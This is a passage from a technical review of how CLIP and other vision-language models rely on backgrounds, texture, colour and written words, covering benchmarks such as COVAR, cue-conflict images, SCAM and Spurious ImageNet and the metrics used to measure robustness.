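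Sun and colleagues label every answer correct, biased or other, and report all three shares. The "other" share is needed because a new prompt or tool can lower the bias rate without making the model more accurate. If a model goes from 40% correct and 55% biased to 40% correct and 30% biased, the share of vague, contradictory or otherwise wrong answers has risen from 5% to 30%. For open-ended and yes/no questions, a language model assigns the labels using the answer's text and a rubric, without the image, so its mistakes affect the reported shares.

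When a question has only two options, such as "Does this dog have four legs?" for a picture of a five-legged dog, every wrong answer matches the prior, so the bias rate equals the error rate. Open counting questions are better, but a model that misses one of the five legs for any reason also gives the prior answer, "four". The original picture can't rule this out, because there the prior and the correct count are both four. A useful control would be an equally small change to an unfamiliar object, for which the model has no prior count.

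### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Comparisons of CLIP with ImageNet classifiers often use whole test sets instead of pairs, and here the models' different starting points matter most. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a shifted test set and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted set, but it loses far more. They measure effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

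$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f))$$

The baseline $\beta$ comes from a line fitted to the log-odds of many standard models' accuracies, where an accuracy $x$ has log-odds $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. For the example, suppose the line has a slope of 1 and passes through the second model. The shift then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant, which takes the second model's odds from 9 (90%) to about 3.2 (76%). The same constant would take the first model's odds from 4 (80%) to about 1.4 (58%). The first model scored 75%, so its effective robustness is about 17 points, and the second model's is zero.

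An intervention can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in that accuracy due to the intervention. On a test of small changes between video frames, models trained to resist adversarial noise had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for ResNet-50, a common network.

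The result also depends on which test set counts as ordinary. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr images with text. When ImageNet accuracy set the baseline, the YFCC models mostly looked more robust. When accuracy on a YFCC test set did, the ImageNet models did. A model scores poorly on a reference set unlike its training data, which lowers the prediction it has to beat. Shi and colleagues therefore predict from both accuracies at once, $x$ on one reference set and $y$ on the other:

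$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = w_x\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+w_y\ln\frac{y}{1-y}+b$$

The weights $w_x$ and $w_y$ and the constant $b$ come from the fit. On one dataset of small images in ten classes, this cut the apparent advantage of ImageNet-trained models from 3.91 points to 0.56. Even with a fair baseline, effective robustness can't show which cue a model uses, because a shifted test set differs from the ordinary one in many ways.

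### Why a drop may not mean reliance

A single edit can have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% when the new background came from another picture of the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Of the 20 points lost with random-class backgrounds, about 14 were also lost when the background still suggested the right class, probably in large part because of rough outlines and other effects of pasting. Xiao and colleagues count only the remaining 6 points as the effect of the background's class.

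Subtracting a control in this way doesn't account for edits that lower accuracy by weakening the evidence about the animal itself. An edit may make the animal harder to see. For example, a grey moth is harder to find on bark than on a leaf, even for a model that doesn't use bark as a clue to the class. An edit may also make two classes easier to confuse, as when warmer light gives a polar bear's coat a brownish tint.

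CounterAnimal, the set with polar bears on snow and on grass, is open to this objection because its two groups contain different photographs. *Concept Regions Matter* attributes much of the drop to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the image and confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested the background explanation with OCCAM, a method that separates the object from its surroundings before classifying it. The gaps for two of the CLIP models, about 10% and 6%, hardly changed. Background reliance alone therefore can't explain those two gaps, although it may explain more of the gap in other models.

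Some edits are designed to change the correct answer without making the image harder. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrors pictures whose correct answer is "left" or "right", which swaps the answer but leaves every object as large and as visible as before. The models' similar accuracy on the two versions suggests that neither is harder. There is no equally clean way to move a cow to a beach, but the tester can at least check the direction of the errors, as with the bias rate for priors. If a model calls the cow a horse, the edit may only have made the animal harder to recognise, but if it answers "seal", the beach is the likelier cause.

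## Changing the background behind an object

CLIP's accuracy at recognising birds depends on the background, which it would not if CLIP relied only on their shape. On Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, OpenAI's CLIP lost 18.2 points of accuracy on waterbirds when the background was land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) also tested a CLIP model trained on 12 million image-text pairs instead of 400 million. The same change reduced that model's accuracy from 80.2% to 48.1%.

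More web data may not be the only way to narrow this gap. CLIPpy, a modified CLIP trained on the same 12 million pairs, lost only 2 points on land (76.9% to 74.9%). Its image encoder was first trained on images alone, and its text encoder on text alone. CLIPpy also summarises a picture by taking the largest value of each feature anywhere in it, while CLIP uses a single summary vector that draws on the whole scene. However, the scoring suited CLIPpy because it matched the text against individual patches of the image and ignored patches that looked like background. The results also varied substantially with the choice of prompts.

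### Adding noise to the object or the background

Two other studies from 2022 measured how much models rely on backgrounds by adding noise to photographs instead of pasting. Noise in one part of a photograph should lower a model's performance only if the model uses that part.

Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or the background in RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, each with an outline of the object. They froze each model's image encoder and trained a small classifier on top, so CLIP was not working zero-shot. Every model scored at least 90% on clean pictures. CLIP tended to have a lower relative foreground sensitivity than networks of the same type trained on labels, meaning it relied relatively more on the background. So did SimCLR, which learned from ImageNet pictures with no text, so training on captions can't be the whole explanation.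 The results also varied by class, and for ships, noise in the background often reduced accuracy more than noise on the ship.

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the test to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 42 models. They had crowd workers judge which internal features of a trained classifier belonged to the object, then used those features to locate the objects. Their score, relative core sensitivity, has the same formula as relative foreground sensitivity and is given in the table as a percentage. A vision transformer (ViT) is a network that cuts the picture into square patches. In "ViT-B/16", B stands for the base size and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

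| Model | Accuracy with noise outside the object | Accuracy with noise on the object | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 69.3% | 58.9% | 14.5 |
| ViT-B/16 trained with labels | 83.5% | 71.5% | 26.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 31.2% | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50 trained with labels | 84.5% | 57.6% | 46.4 |
| MoCo-v3 ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 62.5% | 28.2 |

CLIP's two vision transformers scored lowest of the 42 models, but Swin-B, an ImageNet classifier, was not far above them at 16.7. MoCo-v3 learned its features from ImageNet pictures without labels or text, yet its ResNet-50 scored almost the same as CLIP's ResNet-50. Like the SimCLR result, this suggests that training on captions is not the only cause of CLIP's low scores.

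The comparison is also uneven because the test photographs come from ImageNet's training set, so the ImageNet classifiers had already seen them with their labels. The noise level may also have put transformers at a disadvantage. Moayeri and colleagues found that transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise increased, while ResNets mostly did not. They tried noise levels from 0.12 to 0.82 (the standard deviation, where pixel values run from 0 to 1), while Singla and colleagues used only 0.25.

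### COVAR: 33 kinds of object in 20 settings

A new background, such as a railway track behind a swan, might suggest a different answer, whereas noise only removes evidence. *Concept Regions Matter* introduced COVAR in November 2025, a dataset that tests this effect by placing each object in 20 new settings, including a desert, a marketplace, a living room and a railway track. The researchers used GPT-4o to help choose 33 varied ImageNet classes, including airship, dishwasher, slug and zebra, and selected 50 photographs of each. They instructed Emu2, an image-editing model, to replace the background and leave the object intact. This produced 33 × 50 × 20 = 33,000 pictures.

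Each of these pictures also has 11 geometric variants. Four make the object smaller, two show it from another viewpoint, and the other five are a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a rotation, a sideways or vertical shift, and a crop. Stable Diffusion makes the object smaller by generating more scenery around the picture, which enlarges the canvas by a factor of up to eight. With the variants, COVAR contains 396,000 images.

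When CLIP ViT-B/16 chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, its accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on the 33,000 pictures with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live along streams). CLIP may need the stream to recognise a water ouzel, but a small, drab animal is also easy to miss in a cluttered new scene, and the drop in accuracy fits either explanation.

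It also does not separate either of them from the effects of the editing. Emu2 could have altered the slug along with the ground beneath it, and the 23.78-point difference is between its output and untouched photographs. A fairer comparison would show the same elephant on a savanna and in a living room, with Emu2 supplying both backgrounds.

The wrong answers, such as the trains CLIP reported on railway tracks, are better evidence of reliance on the background. Neither "bullet train" nor "freight car" is among COVAR's 33 classes, so these answers were wrong unless Emu2 had drawn a train. The most frequent answer for deserts, "Arabian camel", is harder to interpret because COVAR contains camels, and some of those answers were correct.

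### How CCI traces an answer to part of the picture

The researchers developed Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI) to find out why CLIP made each error. It estimates how much each part of a picture contributes to the picture's similarity to a text, and it requires no further training of the model.

1. The image encoder divides the picture into patches (14 × 14 of them for ViT-B/16) and computes an embedding for each. A standard grouping algorithm, K-means, sorts the patches into clusters with similar embeddings, such as bird, water and rock.
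2. CCI blocks attention to one cluster at a time. In every layer, it sets the attention scores for that cluster's patches to −∞, so the summary vector that becomes the image embedding receives nothing from them.
3. CCI measures how far the similarity to the text falls. If the similarity is $s$ for the whole picture and $s_k$ with cluster $k$ blocked, the fall is $\Delta s_k = s - s_k$.
4. It divides each fall by the sum of all the falls to get the cluster's weight, and colours the cluster's patches accordingly to make a heat map:

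$$w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

In an invented example, a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "water ouzel". Blocking the bird lowers it to 0.27, blocking the water to 0.21, and blocking the rocks to 0.29. The drops are 0.03, 0.09 and 0.01, so the water gets a weight of about 0.69 and the bird 0.23. The answer is correct, but most of its support comes from the water.

The researchers tested the heat maps by replacing pixels with noise, starting with the ones CCI ranked highest. The better the ranking, the faster accuracy falls. On ImageNet, the area under CLIP's accuracy curve was 0.181 with CCI's ranking and 0.246 with the next best method's, so CCI finds regions that affect CLIP's predictions. It may still miss cues that duplicate each other. If the bird and the stream are each enough to produce a high similarity, blocking only one of them changes little.

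### Sorting the errors

For each error, CCI makes a heat map of the image regions that support the class CLIP wrongly chose. GroundedSAM, a program that outlines objects from a text description, marks the foreground. If the heat map mainly overlaps the background, the error counts as background-driven. Otherwise, GPT-4o judges from the class names alone whether the correct and predicted classes look alike. If they do, as with a chimpanzee and a siamang (a black gibbon), the error counts as fine-grained. The remaining errors come from the foreground but involve classes that look different, as when CLIP names a bucket next to the animal.

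For ViT-B/16 on the pictures with new backgrounds, 15.6% of errors were background-driven and 43.7% fine-grained. On ordinary ImageNet photographs the figures were 9.1% and 46.6%. (On CounterAnimal, only 6.7% of errors were background-driven.)

These are shares of the errors, not of all pictures. ViT-B/16 got 47.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds wrong, so it made background-driven errors on about 7.5% of all those pictures. Yet replacing the backgrounds had lowered its accuracy by 23.78 points. Even if the model had made no background-driven errors on the original photographs, this method could attribute less than a third of that drop to the new backgrounds.

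Damage to the objects during editing may explain some of the rest, but the sorting can also miss real reliance on the background. Suppose an edit moves a polar bear from snow to grass, and CLIP labels it "brown bear". CCI maps only what supports this wrong answer. The animal's shape supports it, so the heat map covers the bear, and GPT-4o will describe the two species as looking alike. The error then counts as fine-grained, although CLIP made it because the snow that had supported "polar bear" was gone.

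The two tools add errors of their own. On 12,419 ordinary ImageNet photographs, GroundedSAM's outlines overlapped with existing annotations by 93% on average, but a tiny object in a generated scene is probably harder to outline. GPT-4o can judge only how two classes usually look, so it might call a submarine and a great white shark different even if they are hard to tell apart in a particular picture.

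### Shrinking the object

The geometric variants show when background-driven errors become common. The table gives results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Its last column is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that were background-driven.

| Picture | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5 |
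| New background, cropped | 54.8% | 13.1% | 5.9 |
| New background, upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2 |
| New background, other viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4 |
| New background, smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4 |

Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much as shrinking the object, but only shrinking the object greatly increased the share of errors driven by the background. In one example, CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track, but when the elephant was smaller, CLIP predicted "freight car" and the heat map shifted to the background. In 16 of the 18 contrastive models tested, the share of errors driven by the background was 1.7 to 2.2 times as high with smaller objects. The exceptions were a SigLIP 2 model, at 1.3 times, and OpenAI's ViT-B/32, at 2.7 times.

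The increase makes sense, because a smaller object provides less evidence and leaves more room for the background. If the largest enlargement multiplies the canvas width by eight, the original picture is only 28 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, which is less than two 16-pixel patches or one 32-pixel patch. The generated scenery probably isn't the main cause of the accuracy loss, because Stable Diffusion also filled the borders of the shifted pictures, and accuracy on those was 51.7%, nearly the same as before the shift. But the smaller objects have much more generated scenery around them, and it could include new objects.

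### Patch size, model size and training data

*Concept Regions Matter* concludes that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. Results from two models trained on DataComp-1B, a curated set of web images and captions, fit this well. On new backgrounds, 23.6% of errors were background-driven with 32-pixel patches and 14.2% with 16-pixel patches. When the object was smaller, the shares were 50.7% and 30.5%. Results from OpenAI's models fit less well. The one with 32-pixel patches had a slightly lower share on new backgrounds (14.0% against 15.6%) and a higher share only when the object was smaller. Patch size therefore seems to matter most for small objects, although both noise studies also found more reliance on the background with larger patches.

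The evidence that curated data helps is weaker. Among four ViT-L/14 models that take 224-pixel images, the background-driven share on new backgrounds was 15.7% for the two trained on curated sets and 17.1% for OpenAI's. It was 16.9% for the one trained on LAION-2B, a larger and less selective web collection. These differences are small, and the DataComp model with 32-pixel patches did much worse than its OpenAI counterpart.

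Larger models got more pictures right but did not make fewer background-driven errors. Accuracy on new backgrounds was 59.7% for ViT-L/14 and 61.6% for the much larger ViT-bigG/14, both trained on LAION-2B. Multiplying each model's error rate by the share of its errors that were background-driven, as in the table, gives about 6.8 such errors per 100 pictures for both. The same calculation gives between 5.5 and 7.5 for 15 of the 18 models, although their accuracies range from 48% to 65%. The other three were the DataComp model with 32-pixel patches (10.4) and two SigLIP 2 models (9.3 and 16.3). SigLIP 2 came out in 2025, so newer contrastive models are not necessarily less prone to these errors.

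### Naming the background in the prompt

If CLIP knows that a dog is on grass, it might give the grass less weight when deciding what the animal is. An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, tried this by adding the context to every candidate caption, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a dog, on the grass" and "a photo of a cat" changes in the same way. CLIP works in two steps. It first picks the best description $z$ of the context, and then picks the class $y$ whose caption, including that description, has the highest similarity to the image $x$:

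$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \text{CLIP}(y, z; x)$$

In the simplified model of Xue and colleagues, where every image feature combines with every text feature, adding "on the grass" to all the captions raises all the scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Any benefit from adding the phrase must come from how the real text encoder combines the words.

The measured gains were small. An and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures in 13 ways, including flips, blur and artificial snow. Naming the alteration correctly in the prompt raised CLIP's accuracy by 1.16 points on average, and letting CLIP infer the alteration raised it by 1.17. But naming the wrong alteration still raised accuracy by 0.57 points, and adding a meaningless string of characters raised it by 0.64, so about half of the improvement did not come from correct information about the picture.

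None of the 13 alterations replaced the background. For backgrounds, An and colleagues show heat maps of individual pictures, including a leopard and a waterbird, in which naming the right setting moves the emphasis towards the animal. They also report better group robustness, or higher accuracy on difficult combinations such as waterbirds on land. COVAR would allow a more direct test, because its makers know which of the 20 backgrounds they requested for each picture.

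## Changing colour, texture and writing on an object

Most people still call a cat a cat when its photograph is redrawn with elephant skin, but a standard ImageNet classifier is more likely to label it an elephant. This kind of edit changes the object's surface and keeps its outline, so it tests a different cue than changing the background does.

### Texture against shape

Robert Geirhos and five co-authors introduced such pictures, called cue-conflict images, in 2019. They made them with style transfer, in which a neural network redraws one picture using the surface patterns of another. The set has 1,280 images in 16 everyday classes. Testers leave out 80 in which the shape and the texture come from the same class. For the rest, they count the answers that name the shape's class ($n_s$) and those that name the texture's class ($n_t$):

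$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the images to contrastive models as a zero-shot task and to 19 generative VLMs as a multiple-choice question. Answers that name neither class are not counted. The last column of the table shows the share of images for which the model named one of the two classes.

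| Model | Shape bias | Named either class |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | – |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 22.3% | 67.3% |
| ViT-B/16 first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled set | 45.4% | 63.7% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 19.7% | 77.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336-pixel images) | 61.5% | 86.8% |
| The same CLIP model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 32.1% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 82.6% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% |
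| GPT-4V (preview) | 47.9% | 69.8% |

CLIP's vision transformer favours shape far more than the ImageNet ResNet-50 does. Training on captions can't be the only reason, because CLIP's own ResNet-50 favours texture as strongly as the ImageNet one. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removes about half of the transformer's shape bias, and Tu and colleagues also found that CLIP's shape bias tends to shrink after this kind of fine-tuning. Training with guidance from language can still shift models from texture towards shape in some set-ups, as it did markedly for the small classifiers in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026).

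The generative VLMs, which date from 2023 and early 2024, had an average shape bias of 61.6%. Many of them use a CLIP encoder, but their shape bias differed from their encoder's by between −9.5 and +7.4 points.

Gavrikov and colleagues then tried to steer the models by changing the question. In the neutral prompt, they asked which option best described the image, and in the others they asked for the primary "shape" or "texture". They also had a language model write new prompts, gave it the resulting accuracy and shape bias, and asked it to try again. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. The neutral prompt gave 68.3%, so the other prompts shifted the model further toward texture than toward shape. The search used the test images, so the same prompts may have less effect on other images.

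People respond to instructions in a similar way. When participants in the 2019 experiment were told to ignore shape, their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%. Editing the picture affects a model much more than editing the question. Adding noise, which hides fine texture, raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias to 89.5%, and shuffling small patches, which destroys the outline, lowered it to 8.4%.

Since a prompt can bring out either the shape or the texture cue, the encoder must pass on some information about both. The language model's output then mostly reflects only one. LLaVA-NeXT 7B assigned nearly all its probability to a single option, and its two most likely options were the shape class and the texture class for only 17.7% of the images.

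### What the shape-bias score leaves out

A model that names the shape for 8% of images and the texture for 2% has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that names them for 80% and 20% (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*). The score can therefore rise when a model gets worse. When Kim, Lee and colleagues stored the weights of several ResNets with less and less numerical precision, ordinary accuracy fell but measured shape bias rose.

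The list of allowed answers also affects the shape share. When convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNets) could choose only among the benchmark's classes, they named the shape for 20% of images on average and the texture for 30%. When the same networks could choose any ImageNet class for the same pictures, the figures were 4% and 21%. Those averages give shape shares of 40% and 16%.

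The pictures are also flawed, because style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) masked the texture out of the background and concluded that the standard score is confounded. Many of the textures are also hard for people to name. Agreement among Kim and colleagues' participants was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

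Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue in a picture of its own. It has 6,000 images, covering ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. A model ranks all its possible labels, and its sensitivity to a cue is the average of one over the rank of the correct label:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

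Each label scores one divided by its rank, so a label in second place earns 1/2 and one in hundredth place earns 1/100. By this measure, an ImageNet ResNet-50 has almost no preference between shape and texture (0.49 for texture, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images). Three open CLIP models preferred shape, but so did DINOv2, a family of encoders trained on images without text. Kim and colleagues trained a small ImageNet classifier on top of each frozen encoder, so the result describes the encoders' features and not zero-shot answers. The result also depends on the two groups of classes being equally easy, because no image sets shape against texture.

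Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed cues instead of putting them in conflict. They cut each of 800 photographs into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, smoothed away fine texture while keeping the edges, or converted the pictures to grey. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each viewer kept.

| Viewer | Pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
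|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Swin, a vision transformer | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost much more from shuffling than from smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues argue that it relies mainly on the shapes of small parts. But the two edits were not equally severe, because shuffling also adds false edges between the pieces and smoothing left about half of the measured texture in place. CLIP came closest to the human results. Better training on labels or a different architecture closes most of the gap between CLIP and the basic ResNet-50, which again leaves a limited role for captions. The CLIP checkpoint came from a library of image classifiers and output ImageNet classes, so it may itself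 have been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

### Colour and material

Removing colour does little harm to the performance of any model in that table. But the grey pictures only take away a cue, so they can't show how a model handles a misleading colour, such as blue on a banana.

Tu and colleagues compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 other models on ImageNet-X, which labels ordinary ImageNet photographs for factors such as pose, colour and texture. On the photographs labelled for colour or texture, the CLIP models had higher effective robustness than the others, with accuracy on the whole of ImageNet-X as the baseline. They had no advantage on backgrounds and did worse on pose and partly visible objects. Fine-tuned CLIP models did worse on texture than zero-shot ones. The photographs are not edited pairs, so an oddly coloured object may also be unusual in other ways.

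ImageNet-D contains diffusion-generated pictures, with splits for background, texture and material. Tu and colleagues had CLIP and LLaVA choose among four classes for each picture. LLaVA did better on the ambiguous pictures, and its lead was larger with Vicuna as the language model than with Mistral. Since LLaVA gets its visual information from a frozen contrastive encoder, some of the evidence it used was probably available to CLIP but had too little effect on CLIP's similarity score.

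For the background split, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* gives an accuracy of 73.3% for LLaVA 1.5 and 78.5% for a SigLIP model that received the object separated from its surroundings. There is no equivalent fix for a strange material, because the misleading cue is on the object. Accuracy on ImageNet-D also can't show how much of the error the material causes, as there is no matching picture of the same object in its usual material. (ImageNet-E, despite the similar name, edits backgrounds and the size, position and direction of objects, so it doesn't test colour or material.)

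The wood edits by Yin and colleagues have such a control, but they test segmentation. A classification test could use the same design, comparing a wooden elephant with an unaltered reconstruction of the original elephant and checking whether the wrong answers are things usually made of wood.

### Writing

Words in a picture affect CLIP more directly. Web captions often repeat text visible in the image, such as a product name or a shop sign. During training, recognising the name on a café's sign therefore helps the encoder match the photograph to the right caption. After training, the word "taxi" on a piece of paper raises the image's similarity to the text "taxi", much as a real taxi would.

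Goh and co-authors described this effect in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), after finding units in CLIP that respond to a concept however it is presented. Researchers now call a misleading label a typographic attack. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traced the effect to parts of the vision transformer that mainly encode words. Intervening on those parts without retraining made classification substantially more robust and improved the answers of several generative VLMs that use such encoders.

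The best measurements come from Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*. Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, which gave 1,162 pictures with 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. The researchers then made a second version of each picture by painting over the writing in the note's own colour. This edit is unusually clean because it removes only the word and leaves the note in place. Each model then chose between the object and the written word.

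| Model | Accuracy with blank note | Accuracy with written word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI (336-pixel images) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 99.3% | 91.1% |
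| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's CLIP model chose the written word for about two-thirds of the pictures. Guessing would give 50%, so the writing biased its answers. Across 99 contrastive models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. The drop rose to 36 points when the researchers typed the same words onto the notes digitally, perhaps because print is easier to read than handwriting. Larger notes lowered accuracy further, but model size made no clear difference.

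Accuracy with the written word depended heavily on training data, ranging from 68.4% to 91.8% among ViT-B/16 models from one team. A model trained on the CommonPool web collection scored 88.7%, but one trained only on the CommonPool images and captions that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as well matched scored 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues think the filter passed CLIP's weakness on to the new model. This is plausible because CLIP would give a high rating to a picture with its caption printed on it.

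Accuracy generally fell as patches got smaller. Among models trained on LAION-2B, it was 74.7% with 32-pixel patches, 69.2% with 16-pixel patches and about 62% to 63% for three of the four models with 14-pixel patches. On COVAR's new backgrounds, by contrast, smaller patches tended to reduce background-driven errors, at least for small objects. Smaller patches probably help the encoder make out both small objects and small letters, so they can reduce errors caused by backgrounds while increasing errors caused by writing.

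The three LLaVA 1.6 models (7B, 13B and 34B) share OpenAI's encoder, the weakest in the table, yet the 34B version was right far more often than the encoder alone. Its language model evidently received enough information about the object to identify it despite the word. In a preliminary experiment, replacing the encoder with a more robust one brought no clear gain and lowered overall performance. The closed models did best, but these figures all come from one style of prompt and from models that newer ones have since replaced.

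Westerhoff and colleagues didn't test ImageNet classifiers. A classifier trained only on class numbers should be much less likely to link the letters t-a-x-i with taxis, although it could learn to do so if its training photographs of taxis show the word. Of the cues in this section, writing is the most plausible case of a new shortcut created by web captions.

### When the surface is the right evidence

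A cue-conflict image contains evidence for two classes, and Gavrikov and colleagues accept that either label could be correct on that evidence alone, so a texture answer is not exactly an error. The human preference for shape is a reasonable standard for cats and trucks, but a honeycomb is easier to recognise by its pattern than by its outline.

In some fields, a strong shape bias would be harmful. Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 separately on several sets of medical images and found that removing colour substantially lowered accuracy on most of them. Doctors also use colour when they examine skin or stained tissue. Removing texture lowered accuracy more on aerial and satellite images than on images from other fields, and a ploughed field differs from a housing estate mainly in texture. Colour would be a spurious feature in these fields only if it came from something like the camera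 or the staining method used at one hospital.

Writing on an object is often the best evidence of what it is. The label on an opaque jar is the only visible sign of whether it contains salt or sugar. "No left turn", one of the phrases in SCAM, is the correct reading of a real road sign, but on a sticky note beside a clock it has no bearing on what the object is. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies a practical case in which misleading stickers are placed among the objects that a household robot has to pick up.

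A model that can't read would pass SCAM but fail on the jar. Among the generative VLMs, those with larger language models tended to be better at both reading text and resisting misleading labels, which suggests that a model doesn't have to trade one ability for the other. A fair test would therefore include two questions about each photograph, one about the object and one about the word on the note, and count the pair as passed only if the model answers both correctly.

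## Web-trained models and ImageNet classifiers compared

CLIP recognises many pictures that ImageNet classifiers get wrong, but in some tests researchers chose the pictures because ImageNet classifiers got them wrong. When researchers used a CLIP model to choose animal photographs instead, ImageNet classifiers did slightly better. These results suggest that web training did less to reduce models' overall reliance on backgrounds than to change which backgrounds mislead them.

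### Test sets that favour CLIP

The best-known evidence for a reduction comes from harder variants of ImageNet. Radford and colleagues compared a large zero-shot CLIP model with ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier. Both scored 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, CLIP scored 88.9% and ResNet-101 scored 37.7%. On ImageNet-A, the scores were 77.1% and 2.7%.

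ImageNet-A contains only photographs that another ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, had misclassified, so a similar network was almost bound to fail. The sketches in ImageNet-R differ from photographs in many ways at once, which is the usual weakness of shifted test sets.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, tested spurious features more directly, by showing models the feature without the object. To find such features, they took a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial noise and split its score for each class into parts:

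$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the score of image $x$ for class $k$, and each $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ is the contribution of one pattern that varies among the training photographs of that class. For hummingbirds, one pattern was a bird feeder, visible in about 15% of the training photographs. To see what a pattern responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it to make $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ as large as possible. For the feeder pattern, the resulting image showed a feeder and no bird. One person checked ten patterns per class, which took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes, and a second person reviewed the findings. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes, including graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala".

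They chose 100 of these features for their test set, Spurious ImageNet, and collected 75 photographs of each without the object. For the feeder feature, they compared a model's probability of "hummingbird" on the feeder photographs with its probability on photographs of hummingbirds. The score (AUC) is the chance that a random hummingbird photograph gets a higher probability than a random feeder photograph. A model that ignores feeders should score close to 1.

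| Network | Training before ImageNet | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | CLIP training on LAION-2B | 0.858 (224-pixel images), 0.879 (384-pixel images) |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k (labelled) | 0.910 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 0.850 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k (labelled) | 0.917 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP training on LAION-2B | 0.912 |

Web training improved ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, but training on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled collection, improved it more. ImageNet-21k has classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it must learn to tell a feeder from a hummingbird. Captions that mention a feeder may have a similar but weaker effect.

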